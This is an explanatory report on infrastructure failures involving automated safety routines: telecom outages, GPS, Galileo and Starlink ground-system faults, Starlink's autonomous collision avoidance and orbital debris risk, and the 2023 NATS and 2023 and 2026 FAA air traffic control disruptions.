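The cause of Verizon's outage is much less clear. People noticed problems shortly before noon in New York, and complaints to the tracking site Downdetector peaked about an hour later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Verizon Issues $20 Credits to Customers Affected by Outage* (2026). The outage lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers. Many of their phones went into SOS mode.

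Verizon called the outage a "software issue" and said it had no indication of a cybersecurity problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was conducting a full review. Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) told Verizon that its public explanation was insufficient and asked for a briefing.

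The FCC opened an inquiry focused on 911 calls. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), it asked whether phones in SOS mode could reach 911 and whether anyone was harmed because they could not. The notice cites a news report of a Verizon customer who had to rely on someone with another carrier to make an emergency call. It does not give a cause, and the FCC does not appear to have published findings since.

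Some articles blamed AI-written code, but they named no source. Verizon and the FCC have not said that AI was involved. There is also no technical account to show whether a safety routine played a part.

### Safety routines and slow recovery

Safety routines directly cut off customers in two of the six outages with a known cause, those at Optus and AT&T. At Facebook, a safety routine prolonged an existing outage. Rogers's routers lacked a limit that could have prevented their failure, and the deletions at Amazon and Cloudflare were ordinary maintenance.

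Rogers and Optus both lost their national networks after a flood of routing information. Rogers's core routers had no limit on this information and crashed, while Optus's routers had one and disconnected. A limit protects the individual router, but the network still fails if the flood reaches every router. A filter where the routes enter can stop the flood earlier, though it may mean losing one connection. Optus later reconfigured its gateway routers to keep large routing changes from spreading, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

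In every case with a detailed timeline, restoring service took much longer than the fault had taken to do its damage:

| Outage | Progress on the original fault | Service back after | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Time not published | More than 5 hours | Engineers had to enter the data centers |
| Rogers, 2022 | Cause found after about 14 hours | About 26 hours | No remote access, and several possible causes |
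| Optus, 2023 | Reboot began after almost 6.5 hours | About 12 hours | Around 100 devices needed a reboot |
| AT&T, 2024 | Change reversed after about 2 hours | More than 12 hours | Phones tried to register all at once |
| Amazon, 2025 | Record restored after 2 hours 37 minutes | About 15 hours | Other services had built up backlogs |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | Program stopped after 50 minutes | About 5 hours | The program had deleted settings as well as routes |

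Devices can disconnect quickly because each can do it alone, without a working network, but reconnecting them usually takes coordination. Engineers have to reach the equipment, find out what happened and bring users back at a rate the network can handle, and the outage may have cut off the connections and tools they need.

Speed also affected how much was lost. AT&T's protect mode disconnected the whole network within three minutes of the faulty change, before anyone could intervene. Cloudflare's program withdrew prefixes gradually and at that rate would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all, so an engineer had time to stop it with about three quarters still in place.

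## 2016 to 2026: satellites, from wrong time signals to automatic collision avoidance

Satellite services, like the Optus and AT&T networks, can fail while most of their equipment still works. Faults on the ground disrupted GPS in 2016, Galileo in 2019 and Starlink in 2025, while the satellites themselves kept working. Software also steers satellites away from each other, and if it failed for long enough, satellites could collide, causing damage that restarting the software would not repair.

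### GPS, January 25 and 26, 2016

GPS uses its own continuous time scale. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, occasionally gains a second to stay aligned with the Earth's rotation. GPS satellites therefore also broadcast the numbers that receivers need to convert GPS time to UTC. In January 2016, half of the satellites broadcast incorrect conversion numbers.

The US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite, launched in 1990. The removal exposed a fault in the ground software, according to an Air Force statement reproduced in *GPS Anomaly Event*, a case study by Chronos Technology, a British company that supports timing equipment. The software computed a faulty set of conversion numbers, and routine uploads then sent it to one satellite after another. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues report in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that the error reached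 15 satellites in a little over eight hours.

Leaving out whole seconds, a receiver calculates the difference between the two times like this:

difference = fixed offset + drift rate × time since the reference date

The faulty set had a fixed offset of −13.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a reference date of May 11, 2014, about 625 days earlier. Over that time, the drift added up to 0.7 microseconds. Receivers that used the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds, and those that ignored the drift were wrong by 13.7, which is why both figures appear in accounts of the event. Either error is about nine times what today's 5G networks can tolerate. Navigation was unaffected because receivers calculate positions from GPS time, not UTC.

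The first bad data went out at 23:26 UTC, and the people running GPS did not notice. An alarm went off in a British telecom network 55 minutes later. At 02:00 an engineer, woken by their operations center, called Chronos for help. The Air Force confirmed the problem at 07:49, three minutes after the fifteenth satellite had started broadcasting the error. Corrected uploads began at 11:43 and reached the last satellite at 13:11. Once the operators had the right numbers, they fixed ten satellites an hour, while they normally make little more than one upload an hour.

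*The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports that many thousands of clocks set by GPS were wrong that night. One global phone network supported by Chronos Technology produced nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 of its timing units fell back on their internal clocks because they had no second time source. Chronos credits good internal clocks and its own staff with preventing disruption to its customers' traffic. It mentions "more catastrophic" effects on networks it did not support, but gives no details.

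The faulty numbers were valid only for six days in May 2014, so any receiver that checked the date could reject them, and many did. Kovach and colleagues also found that every place on Earth always had at least one satellite in view with correct data. They recommended checking data on the ground before each upload and monitoring the signals better afterwards.

### Galileo, July 2019

Europe's Galileo system failed more completely on July 10, 2019. A receiver works out its position from the satellites' positions and clocks, which the satellites cannot determine precisely enough by themselves. Software on the ground normally calculates them and uploads the results, sometimes several times an hour, but that day the calculation failed.

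The failure came during an upgrade meant to make Galileo more robust, according to slides by ESA, the European Space Agency. DLR (2019), the German aerospace center, reported that the disruption affected equipment at both of Galileo's control centers, in Italy and at DLR's own site in Germany. Normally each center can take over from the other, but the European Commission said this redundancy was unavailable during the upgrade (quoted in Inside GNSS's *Lessons to Be Learned From Galileo Signal Outage*).

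An independent inquiry blamed Galileo's July outage on the mishandling of temporary equipment and a defective installation, according to de Selding in *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*. Hubert, citing a conference presentation in *The July Galileo Outage*, adds that the system's reference clock had developed an anomaly, and that it was in an unusual configuration at the time. So people's mistakes with equipment started the outage, and autonomous software played at most a secondary part.

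The software does help explain why recovery took a week. If a satellite's clock is three billionths of a second slow, the satellite appears to be about a meter farther away than it is. The ground software can tell a clock error from an orbit error only by following the satellite for some time, and it normally starts from a recent, accurate estimate. After the long interruption, the operators had to start without one. Hubert notes that a running backup center could have supplied an estimate.

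Services resumed on July 18, after six days of interruption according to a European Parliament resolution published on EUR-Lex. Companies that had built products around Galileo noticed the outage, but many phone users may not have, because phones usually combine Galileo with GPS. A commentator quoted by Inside GNSS complained that the first official notice appeared 14 hours after the failure. An industry executive told the magazine that the satellites' health signal had shown no problem until the very end. If so, receivers that relied on this signal had no warning.

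The Commission published a summary of the inquiry's findings but not the detailed analysis of the causes. Spaceopal, the company that operates Galileo, said in its statement *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) that the inquiry did not hold the operator responsible.

### Starlink, July 24, 2025

Starlink's worldwide outage was much shorter. It began at about 19:13 UTC, and most places had service again by 21:40.

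In *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes, observing from outside, concluded that Starlink's control plane, which runs on the ground, had failed, and not the satellites. Service failed everywhere at once and stayed down for longer than a full orbit, which takes each satellite 91 to 95 minutes. If some satellites had broken, service would have failed and recovered in each region as they passed overhead. Some users' terminals searched for a satellite and found none. Others got through to a ground station, but their traffic went no further.

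That fits SpaceX's explanation, a "failure of key internal software services". According to a trade report cited by ThousandEyes, the company told resellers that the trouble came from an "upgrade procedure" on the computer clusters that run the control plane.

Neither explanation covers which services failed, what the change was, whether a person or an automated system started the upgrade, whether SpaceX had first tried it on a small part of the network, or why no backup took over. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether one service brought down the others in a cascade or the same fault disabled all of them together.

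All three outages followed a change on the ground, and the satellites stayed in their orbits. Avoidance software carries a different kind of risk because it moves satellites.

### How a satellite avoids a collision

Satellites in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometers high, travel at around 27,000 kilometers an hour. Two objects on crossing paths typically meet at about 10 kilometers a second, too fast for anyone to react at the last moment. Operators therefore work with conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches. The process has three steps:

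1. Operators publish the predicted paths of their satellites, with an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be. A US military unit compares these paths with those of other tracked objects every eight hours.
2. Software calculates the probability of a collision from the predicted distance and the uncertainty in both paths.
3. If the probability exceeds the operator's threshold, the satellite maneuvers. Usually it speeds up or slows down slightly, so that it reaches the crossing point at a different time from the other object.

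Starlink's system plans collision-avoidance maneuvers without human involvement, and Starlink takes responsibility for moving its satellites by default (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026, *Averting 'Gravity'*). This makes the system one of the largest examples of autonomous software in daily use.

Most operators maneuver a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. Starlink uses a far stricter threshold of 3 in 10 million, according to a report to the FCC (SpaceX, 2026). An operator would expect about one collision if it ignored 10,000 conjunctions just under the usual threshold, or more than 3 million just under Starlink's.

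A stricter threshold leads to more maneuvers. From December 2025 to May 2026, Starlink's first-generation satellites made 65,137 maneuvers and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total of 207,152, or one every 76 seconds, was 39% higher than the 148,696 of the previous six months. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, calculates that the yearly total was more than three times that of 2024.

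These figures partly reflect SpaceX's caution. As de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, the company lowered its threshold in that earlier period, which makes it hard to tell how much more crowded the orbits had become.

Very few of the maneuvers prevented a collision. If the risk had been exactly 3 in 10 million each time, the 207,152 maneuvers together would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. The true number is probably higher, because some of the risks must have been well above the threshold. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads a space safety association, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", because changes in air drag make their paths hard to predict. Unnecessary maneuvers use fuel, but an operator cannot know in advance which warnings are false.

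### The operators' case

SpaceX argues that its automation makes space safer, and the absence of collisions supports this claim. Even critics of crowded orbits accept much of it. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) write in *An Orbital House of Cards* that active management of constellations seems to be the only reason satellites have not had a major collision recently.

SpaceX also takes on avoidance work that other operators could share. Apart from conjunctions covered by special agreements, other operators' satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in those six months. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two operators usually divide the responsibility by time. The other satellite acts first, and Starlink can still move shortly before the approach if the risk remains, so the operators don't have to discuss every conjunction.

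SpaceX complains mainly about the data it gets from others. Some operators never publish their satellites' paths or leave out contact details. Some publish paths that are physically impossible, or maneuver at short notice without telling anyone. Newly launched satellites can go unscreened for a day to several weeks, until the US military has cataloged them. SpaceX has an interest in blaming others, since it wants permission for many more satellites, but these are real weaknesses in the system. Even an avoidance program that works perfectly will make the wrong move if the data gives the wrong position for the other satellite.

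Poor communication has already caused damage. In 2009 the working satellite Iridium 33 collided with the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. Thiele and colleagues attribute the collision mainly to operators having too little information about planned maneuvers. They also describe a close call in 2019, when a bug in SpaceX's alert system kept its staff from seeing that the risk of a collision with an ESA satellite had risen. ESA moved its satellite instead.

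### When one maneuver forces another

A satellite that moves to avoid debris may end up closer to a neighbor in its own constellation. The neighbor may then have to move too, which brings it closer to the next satellite. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, argue that this happens constantly in the Starlink constellation.

Their model resembles cars on a ring road, where each driver watches only the car in front. Each satellite adjusts its speed according to the gap ahead, its own speed and the speed of the satellite ahead. For small disturbances, the rule is:

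change of speed = *a* × gap error − *b* × own speed error + *c* × speed error of the satellite ahead

The errors are deviations from the planned formation, and *a*, *b* and *c* measure how strongly the software reacts to each of them. All three are positive, and *b* is larger than *c*. A disturbance is then certain to die out, however many satellites are in the ring, only if:

*b*² − *c*² − 2*a* ≥ 0

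A large *a* violates this condition because the satellites then react so strongly to a shrinking gap that each overcorrects and disturbs the next one even more. After 22 satellites, the disturbance is about eight times as large if each satellite deviates 10% more than the one before, and about a tenth as large if each deviates 10% less. Phantom traffic jams form in a similar way when each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front.

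SpaceX does not publish its avoidance rule, so Chen and colleagues estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from the minute-by-minute satellite positions it does publish. They used 14.4 billion of these records, from December 2022 to January 2024. Most of the time, *a* was about a hundred times as large as *b*² or *c*², so the condition for stability did not hold.

The researchers also found chains in the data, in which one maneuver led to another. In June 2023 a small NASA satellite, TROPICS-07, approached Starlink-2068 with a collision probability of 1.6 in 100,000, above Starlink's threshold for maneuvering at the time. Starlink-2068 moved, starting a chain that went on for 22 steps. One piece of debris from a Russian anti-satellite test led to 27 additional maneuvers. On average, 81.4% of the maneuvers that Starlink satellites made to avoid one another belonged to such chains.

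In practice an unstable chain eventually stops, although in theory it could continue forever. A satellite that changes speed also changes altitude, so after enough steps two neighbors are far enough apart in height to pass safely. The chains found in the data used fuel and may have interrupted service, but did not cause a collision.

The evidence for the chains is indirect. Chen and colleagues counted a maneuver as part of a chain if a satellite's move narrowed the gap to a neighbor and the neighbor later slowed down. A routine orbit correction could look the same. In their model, each satellite reacts only to its nearest neighbor, which may not be how SpaceX's software works.

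Chen and colleagues may also overestimate the lost lifetime. They assume that a satellite has fuel for 350 avoidance maneuvers and conclude that the chains waste almost 80% of the constellation's potential lifetime. But Starlink satellites now average 36 to 46 maneuvers a year, depending on the generation. At that rate, 350 maneuvers would last about eight to ten years, longer than the five-year working life that Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, assumes for constellation satellites. Running out of maneuvers would become a problem only if the rate kept rising.

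Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite also account for the gap behind it. A disturbance would then spread in both directions and fade. In their replay of Starlink's 2023 conjunctions, this rule removed about 80% of the extra maneuvers.

SpaceX does not appear to have replied to the paper. Its 2026 report to the FCC lists the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often, and all ten belong to other operators. The paper could still be right, because the some 10,000 Starlink satellites could dodge one another very often without any single one making the list.

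### The CRASH Clock

Avoidance software matters more as orbits fill up. Thiele and colleagues measure this with their CRASH Clock, the average time until two objects would come close enough to collide if every satellite suddenly stopped maneuvering. It fell from 164 days at the start of 2018 to 5.5 days by June 2025 and 2.5 days by May 4, 2026.

The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. For satellites of one kind at one altitude, the formula is:

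close approaches per second = ½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*

Here *n* is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, *A* is the area around a satellite within which another is too close, *v* is the typical speed at which two satellites meet, and *V* is the volume they share. Thiele and colleagues apply the formula to the most crowded Starlink shell, a layer about 30 kilometers thick at an altitude of 550 kilometers. The shell has a volume *V* of about 18 billion cubic kilometers and a density *n* of about 2 satellites per 10 million cubic kilometers. They count an approach within about 10 meters as a possible collision, so *A* is 300 square meters, or 0.0003 square kilometers. The typical meeting speed *v* is 10 kilometers a second, or four thirds of the orbital speed, which is the average when orbits cross at random angles.

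1. In one second, a satellite sweeps through 0.0003 × 10 = 0.003 cubic kilometers.
2. That volume contains on average 0.003 × 0.0000002 other satellites, or 6 in 10 billion. A single satellite would therefore wait about 53 years for such a close approach.
3. The shell contains about 3,600 satellites. Multiplying by this number gives 2.2 in a million per second.
4. Each approach involves two satellites, so step 3 counts it twice. The correct rate is half as large, about 1.1 in a million per second. That is 0.09 a day, or one approach every 11 days.

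The paper gives the 2.2 in a million from step 3 as its result. This appears to be a mistake, because the daily rate and the 11 days it gives next match the halved figure.

Because *n* is squared, doubling the number of satellites in a shell quadruples the number of close approaches. This explains most of the clock's rapid fall since 2018. Adding up all altitudes, with debris and old rocket stages included, gives the clock's value of 5.5 days for June 2025.

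Close approaches happen at random, so one could come much earlier than the average. If the clock stands at *T* days, the chance of at least one possible collision within *t* days is:

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

For one day without maneuvers, this gives 0.6% in 2018, 17% in June 2025 and 33% in May 2026.

The risk also depends on how long a software failure lasts. By the same formula, a fault that stopped all avoidance in the summer of 2025 would have carried about a 2% chance of a possible collision if it had lasted two and a half hours, like Starlink's outage, and about 66% if it had lasted six days, like Galileo's. Neither outage is known to have affected collision avoidance.

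The clock may overstate the risk because two satellites that pass within 10 meters of each other will often miss, depending on how their solar panels are turned. With distances based on the average size of a satellite, the clock for June 2025 rises from 5.5 days to 23, and the chance of a collision in one day falls from 17% to about 4%. The formula also assumes that satellites are spread at random, although operators arrange them to keep them apart, and that arrangement would take some time to break down. This assumption doesn't seem to exaggerate the risk, at least for approaches within 100 meters. Thiele and colleagues simulated the actual orbits and found one such approach every 42 minutes, while the formula predicts one every 60 minutes.

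A complete loss of control over every satellite is also unlikely, since many operators run their own systems. A solar storm could come closest to causing one. In May 2024, a storm heated and expanded the upper atmosphere, and nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit maneuvered within three days to offset the extra drag. So many unplanned maneuvers made conjunctions very hard to predict. In such conditions, the uncertainty about a satellite's position can grow to several kilometers, and avoidance software may run normally but be unable to determine which way to move the satellite.

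### Why a first collision is not a runaway

The clock measures the time to a first collision. The better-known danger is a runaway, often called the Kessler syndrome. In a runaway, collisions produce fragments faster than air drag removes them, and the fragments cause further collisions. This would be a true cascade, but it would take decades or centuries to develop.

A rough calculation shows why. Lewis assumes that a satellite breakup produces 112 fragments heavy enough to shatter another satellite. If they all stayed in the crowded shell from the example, nobody maneuvered, and any pass within 5 meters counted as a hit, the next satellite would shatter after almost two years on average. Real fragments spread over many altitudes, drag gradually removes them, and satellites can dodge the ones that radar can track. But smaller fragments are far more numerous and could damage satellites sooner.

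Thiele and colleagues compare a first major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Satellites would keep operating afterward, but they would face greater risk for a long time. The 2009 collision, at an altitude of about 790 kilometers, produced more than 2,300 cataloged fragments, about 700 of which were still in orbit in 2026.

Some researchers think Kessler syndrome, a runaway chain of collisions, has already begun at certain altitudes. A 2025 study by Lewis and Donald Kessler found too many objects between 520 and 1,000 kilometers for long-term stability. But their model assumed that no satellite could maneuver, and Lewis now considers the result probably too pessimistic because so many of the objects were Starlink satellites, which can maneuver.

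Lewis's 2026 paper gives avoidance full credit. It assumes that maneuvers prevent 99% of the collisions that would otherwise occur and that only 1% of satellites fail. It also places each constellation in an otherwise empty orbit. For each one, the model calculates two limits:

- Above the lower limit the constellation is unstable, which means that its fragments increase until they level off.
- Above the upper limit there is a runaway, and the fragments keep increasing indefinitely.

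Of 16 constellations, most of them planned or only partly launched, six may exceed the upper limit and three more may exceed the lower one. Some of the six exceed the upper limit only if their satellites are heavier than the company's first satellite or have no engines. SpaceX's planned million orbital data centers and China's Guowang constellation exceed it even if neither condition holds.

In the model, Eutelsat Next, with 528 planned satellites, is unstable, while a planned Starlink phone service with 15,000 is not. Much of the difference is due to altitude, because the denser air at lower altitudes removes fragments sooner. At 1,800 kilometers the air is so thin that the model's upper limit is less than one satellite of the kind Lewis assumed.

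### How far avoidance can keep up

Lewis told Pultarova that SpaceX is "doing an excellent job", but he still expects a Starlink collision. Each maneuver reduces the risk of a collision to about one in a million. SpaceX could reach a million maneuvers by June 2027, and may make more than a million a year by 2030. If each maneuver leaves a one-in-a-million risk, a million maneuvers would result in one collision on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

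That may overstate the risk. If each maneuver brings the probability of a collision below SpaceX's own threshold of 3 in 10 million, a million maneuvers leave at most a 26% chance of a collision. The remaining risk still grows with every satellite added. SpaceX can reduce it by lowering the threshold again, but that would require more maneuvers.

Lewis's model and most others treat the success rate of avoidance as fixed. Gopalan and Honnappa suggest that it would fall just when satellites needed it most, because tracking thousands of new fragments and planning around them takes computing power and time. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a fragment on a collision course is:

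*f* + (1 − *f*) × *q*/(*q* + *Q*)

Here *f* is the rate at which avoidance fails when there are no fragments, *q* is the number of fragments and *Q* is a measure of the system's capacity. If *f* is 5%, avoidance fails more than half the time when *q* equals *Q*.

At the same launch rate, the orbit can then settle into either of two stable states, one with few fragments and one with many. If launches rise past a tipping point, the orbit moves to the state with many fragments. Operators would have to cut launches well below the tipping point to recover, because the fragments keep the failure rate high. Metastable failures in computer networks work in much the same way, with retries in place of debris.

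In this model, making the software more reliable by reducing *f* from 10% to 0.5% lets operators launch 56% more satellites before the orbit tips. But once it has tipped, they must cut launches by 39% to recover, compared with 15% when *f* is 10%. The number of fragments is a poor warning sign because it stays low for a while after launches have passed the tipping point.

Gopalan and Honnappa chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to match a real orbit, so the percentages are not forecasts. Their model also assumes that working satellites never hit one another, and the number of fragments in it always levels off, whereas in Lewis's model it can grow without limit. No one knows how quickly real avoidance systems would lose effectiveness after a major collision, because none has been through one with orbits as crowded as they are today.

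## 2023 to 2026: air traffic control stopped by its own data and telecom systems

When air traffic control has a fault, controllers can keep more aircraft from taking off, but they cannot stop those already in flight, just as operators cannot stop a satellite in orbit when its avoidance software fails. In the United States, an order to hold aircraft on the ground is called a ground stop. The FAA issued nationwide ground stops in January 2023 and November 2026, and British controllers sharply restricted departures in August 2023. In all three cases, the problem was unreliable data or telecom lines on the ground, not the aircraft.

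### Britain, August 28, 2023

NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace, gets its flight plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. An airline's plan lists waypoints, the named positions along the route. Eurocontrol adds more waypoints and sends NATS both the original plan and the longer list. A NATS program called FPRSA-R then picks out the British part of the route for the controllers.

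At 8:32 a.m. on a public holiday, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel of outside experts wrote for the British regulator, reconstructs the next few seconds:

1. The program found the waypoint where the flight would enter British airspace.
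2. It looked for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added this waypoint, so it was not in the airline's original plan, and the program rejected it.
3. The next waypoint, ETRAT, was missing from the original plan too.
4. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it. But in that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

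The flight now seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it. The program raised a "critical exception", an error it could not handle, then disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, processed the same plan and failed in the same way. Both were out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint. This rarely matters, and FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this failure. According to NATS's final report, six conditions had to coincide. For example, one of the two waypoints had to come before Britain on the route and the other after it, and the real exit point had to be missing from the original flight plan.

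NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate codes and covered it in the program's specification. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code, and neither company found the omission in testing.

### Why the program shut itself down

Controllers rely on flight plans to know where each aircraft is going, so a wrong route on their screens could be dangerous. NATS (2023) explains in its preliminary report that safety-critical software should stop and leave the decision to people if it cannot continue safely. This is another case of self-isolation, with a clearer justification than in a phone network.

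NATS told the panel that the program did not skip the one bad plan because it had no way to determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The error had also kept the program from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must never lose a message, because later messages update earlier ones and may be useless without them.

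The panel disagreed with these arguments and concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside. That would have kept the wrong route off the controllers' screens just as effectively as the shutdown did. To guard against a wider fault, the program could still have shut down if several plans had failed in a row.

Giving the same plan to the backup is even harder to justify. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it was vulnerable to a common-mode failure like AT&T's in 1990. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere. Neither company knew of any air traffic service that used different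 backup software for flight plans.

### Six hours to remove one message

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help. The program that delivers flight plans keeps each message in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms processing it. FPRSA-R never confirmed the Paris plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time FPRSA-R reconnected, it received the plan again and shut down. The engineers had paused new messages but did not know that this one was waiting in a separate queue.

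The error log did not identify the plan. The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the company's engineers had explained how to isolate the message, although nobody yet understood why it caused the error. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

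The controllers' system holds flight data for the next four hours to give engineers time for repairs, but the data becomes outdated as flights change their routes, speeds or altitudes. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the program handled about 800 an hour at busy times. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. It could hold back only flights from Europe and neighboring regions, and most flights from North America were already on their way. Staff prioritized updating the data for aircraft in the air.

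NATS found no safety incidents. About 2,000 fewer flights than expected used British airspace that day, a quarter of the total. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

More staff could have reduced the disruption. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to handle 80% of the program's work by hand. Over the program's first five years, that would have cost about £54 million, less than this outage did. But NATS expected people to make more errors than the program, and the panel accepted that such a large expansion was not justified.

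### The United States, January 11, 2023

Seven months earlier, the FAA had ordered the first nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001, after the system that sends pilots notices about hazards and other changes failed. The FAA held departures to "validate the integrity of flight and safety information", according to AllSides' *FAA computer outage grounds all domestic departures* (2023).

The FAA found that contract workers had accidentally deleted critical files, though some people had at first feared a cyberattack, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). Shepardson's *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* reports that the ground stop lasted 90 minutes and disrupted 11,000 flights.

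### The United States, November 13, 2026

The next nationwide ground stop lasted more than four hours. It began with work on the telecom network that connects thousands of FAA sites. The contractor L3Harris and its predecessor have run this network since 2002, and L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million for it in fiscal 2026.

Much of the network still used copper lines, on which each call or data stream has its own fixed slot. L3Harris was replacing them with fiber-optic lines that carry packets. Each converted site needs a device to translate between the two systems. The devices came from Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The FAA had tested the model for a year, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, and 68 earlier installations had caused no trouble.

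The next site was a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary account that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on December 1. An L3Harris technician tried to install the device on October 21 but stopped when he could not get it to work. He returned on November 13 and had trouble again. He did not know that a fault in the new fiber line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The device then flooded the network with messages over the site's backup copper line.

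When the El Dorado device came on, a device that had been in place for about three weeks at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* notes that investigators had not explained this.

The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern network could easily handle that many, as Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* points out, but the FAA's older equipment could not. A router that receives too many requests has less capacity for other data, so radar and radio signals can arrive late or break up.

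Staff at the Indianapolis control center were the first to have trouble talking to pilots. Soon 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centers, which handle high-altitude traffic, had unreliable radio and radar data. The FAA could not find the cause, so it stopped departures nationwide, at 3:54 p.m. Eastern according to IBTimes UK or at about 3:30 according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Hours after the trouble began, an FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado. L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, which stabilized the network, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

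About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Airlines canceled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* gives the same figure for "disrupted" flights, so the total may include some delays. The Straits Times also reports that 1.5 million passengers were affected.

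As a precaution, technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices, and the FAA suspended further installations. Air Space Intelligence, which makes an AI tool that the FAA had recently begun to introduce, denied any connection with the ground stop.

### Four explanations of the flood

The FAA, L3Harris, HPE and Cisco, which made the older routers, all had a part in the network. They mostly agree that messages from the new equipment overwhelmed the old, but they disagree about who should have prevented it.

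The government mainly blames L3Harris. Bedford cited an improper configuration and a bad installation. He also said the outage had exposed a design flaw that the FAA had since taken steps to fix. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the device was sound and called the outage "our vendor's error", according to MeriTalk. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the company better.

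L3Harris blames an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fiber. It says it has upgraded thousands of FAA sites without disrupting air traffic. It has asked a router manufacturer for a software change but did not name the company in its statement. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* reports that HPE said nobody had asked it for an update. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times reports that the request went to Cisco.

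HPE says its device worked as the installer had configured it. In *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (Burke, 2026), Neri, the company's chief executive, says the device was a converter between the two kinds of line, not a router. He says multicasting, which sends the same data to many recipients at once, was on although this use did not require it.

Cisco has not commented publicly, but the Journal saw Cisco's internal report. According to the report, L3Harris had put devices at El Dorado, on the edge of the network, that had a broadcasting feature turned on. Such devices belong at the center. The report also says that L3Harris was slow to detect the problem, which prolonged it, and that the two companies' equipment can work together if integrated properly.

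These explanations can be reconciled, because two devices can be incompatible with one setting and work well together with another. HPE's statement that its device worked as configured does not show that the configuration was sensible, and Neri's own remark suggests that it was not. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* says the feature was on by default. If so, HPE chose a default that was risky for this use, and L3Harris failed to change it.

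All four also have interests at stake. L3Harris could lose a contract worth nearly $1 billion a year, and HPE and Cisco want to defend their products. Duffy is asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernize air traffic control, including a new network that L3Harris would not own.

The technical mechanism is only partly known. Nobody has published which protocol the devices used for their connection attempts, how the faulty fiber line caused an unnecessary feature to flood the other devices, or why the Amarillo device began flooding them too. Duffy said the messages circulated repeatedly, which would resemble the ARPANET flood of 1980, but no public technical report confirms this. Bedford described a "cascading event", but the published accounts do not establish a cascade in the strict sense, because two devices flooding all the others would be enough to explain the outage.

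### What the inspector general has to settle

On December 2, Duffy asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's work and audit the FAA's oversight of it. The questions include whether the company broke its contract, misrepresented facts or submitted false claims.

Duffy told senators that L3Harris would not hand over the network logs from November 13. But L3Harris says it gave the FAA full access and that FAA officials began reading the logs at its headquarters the next day. The FAA was still evaluating its own analysis of the cause in early December.

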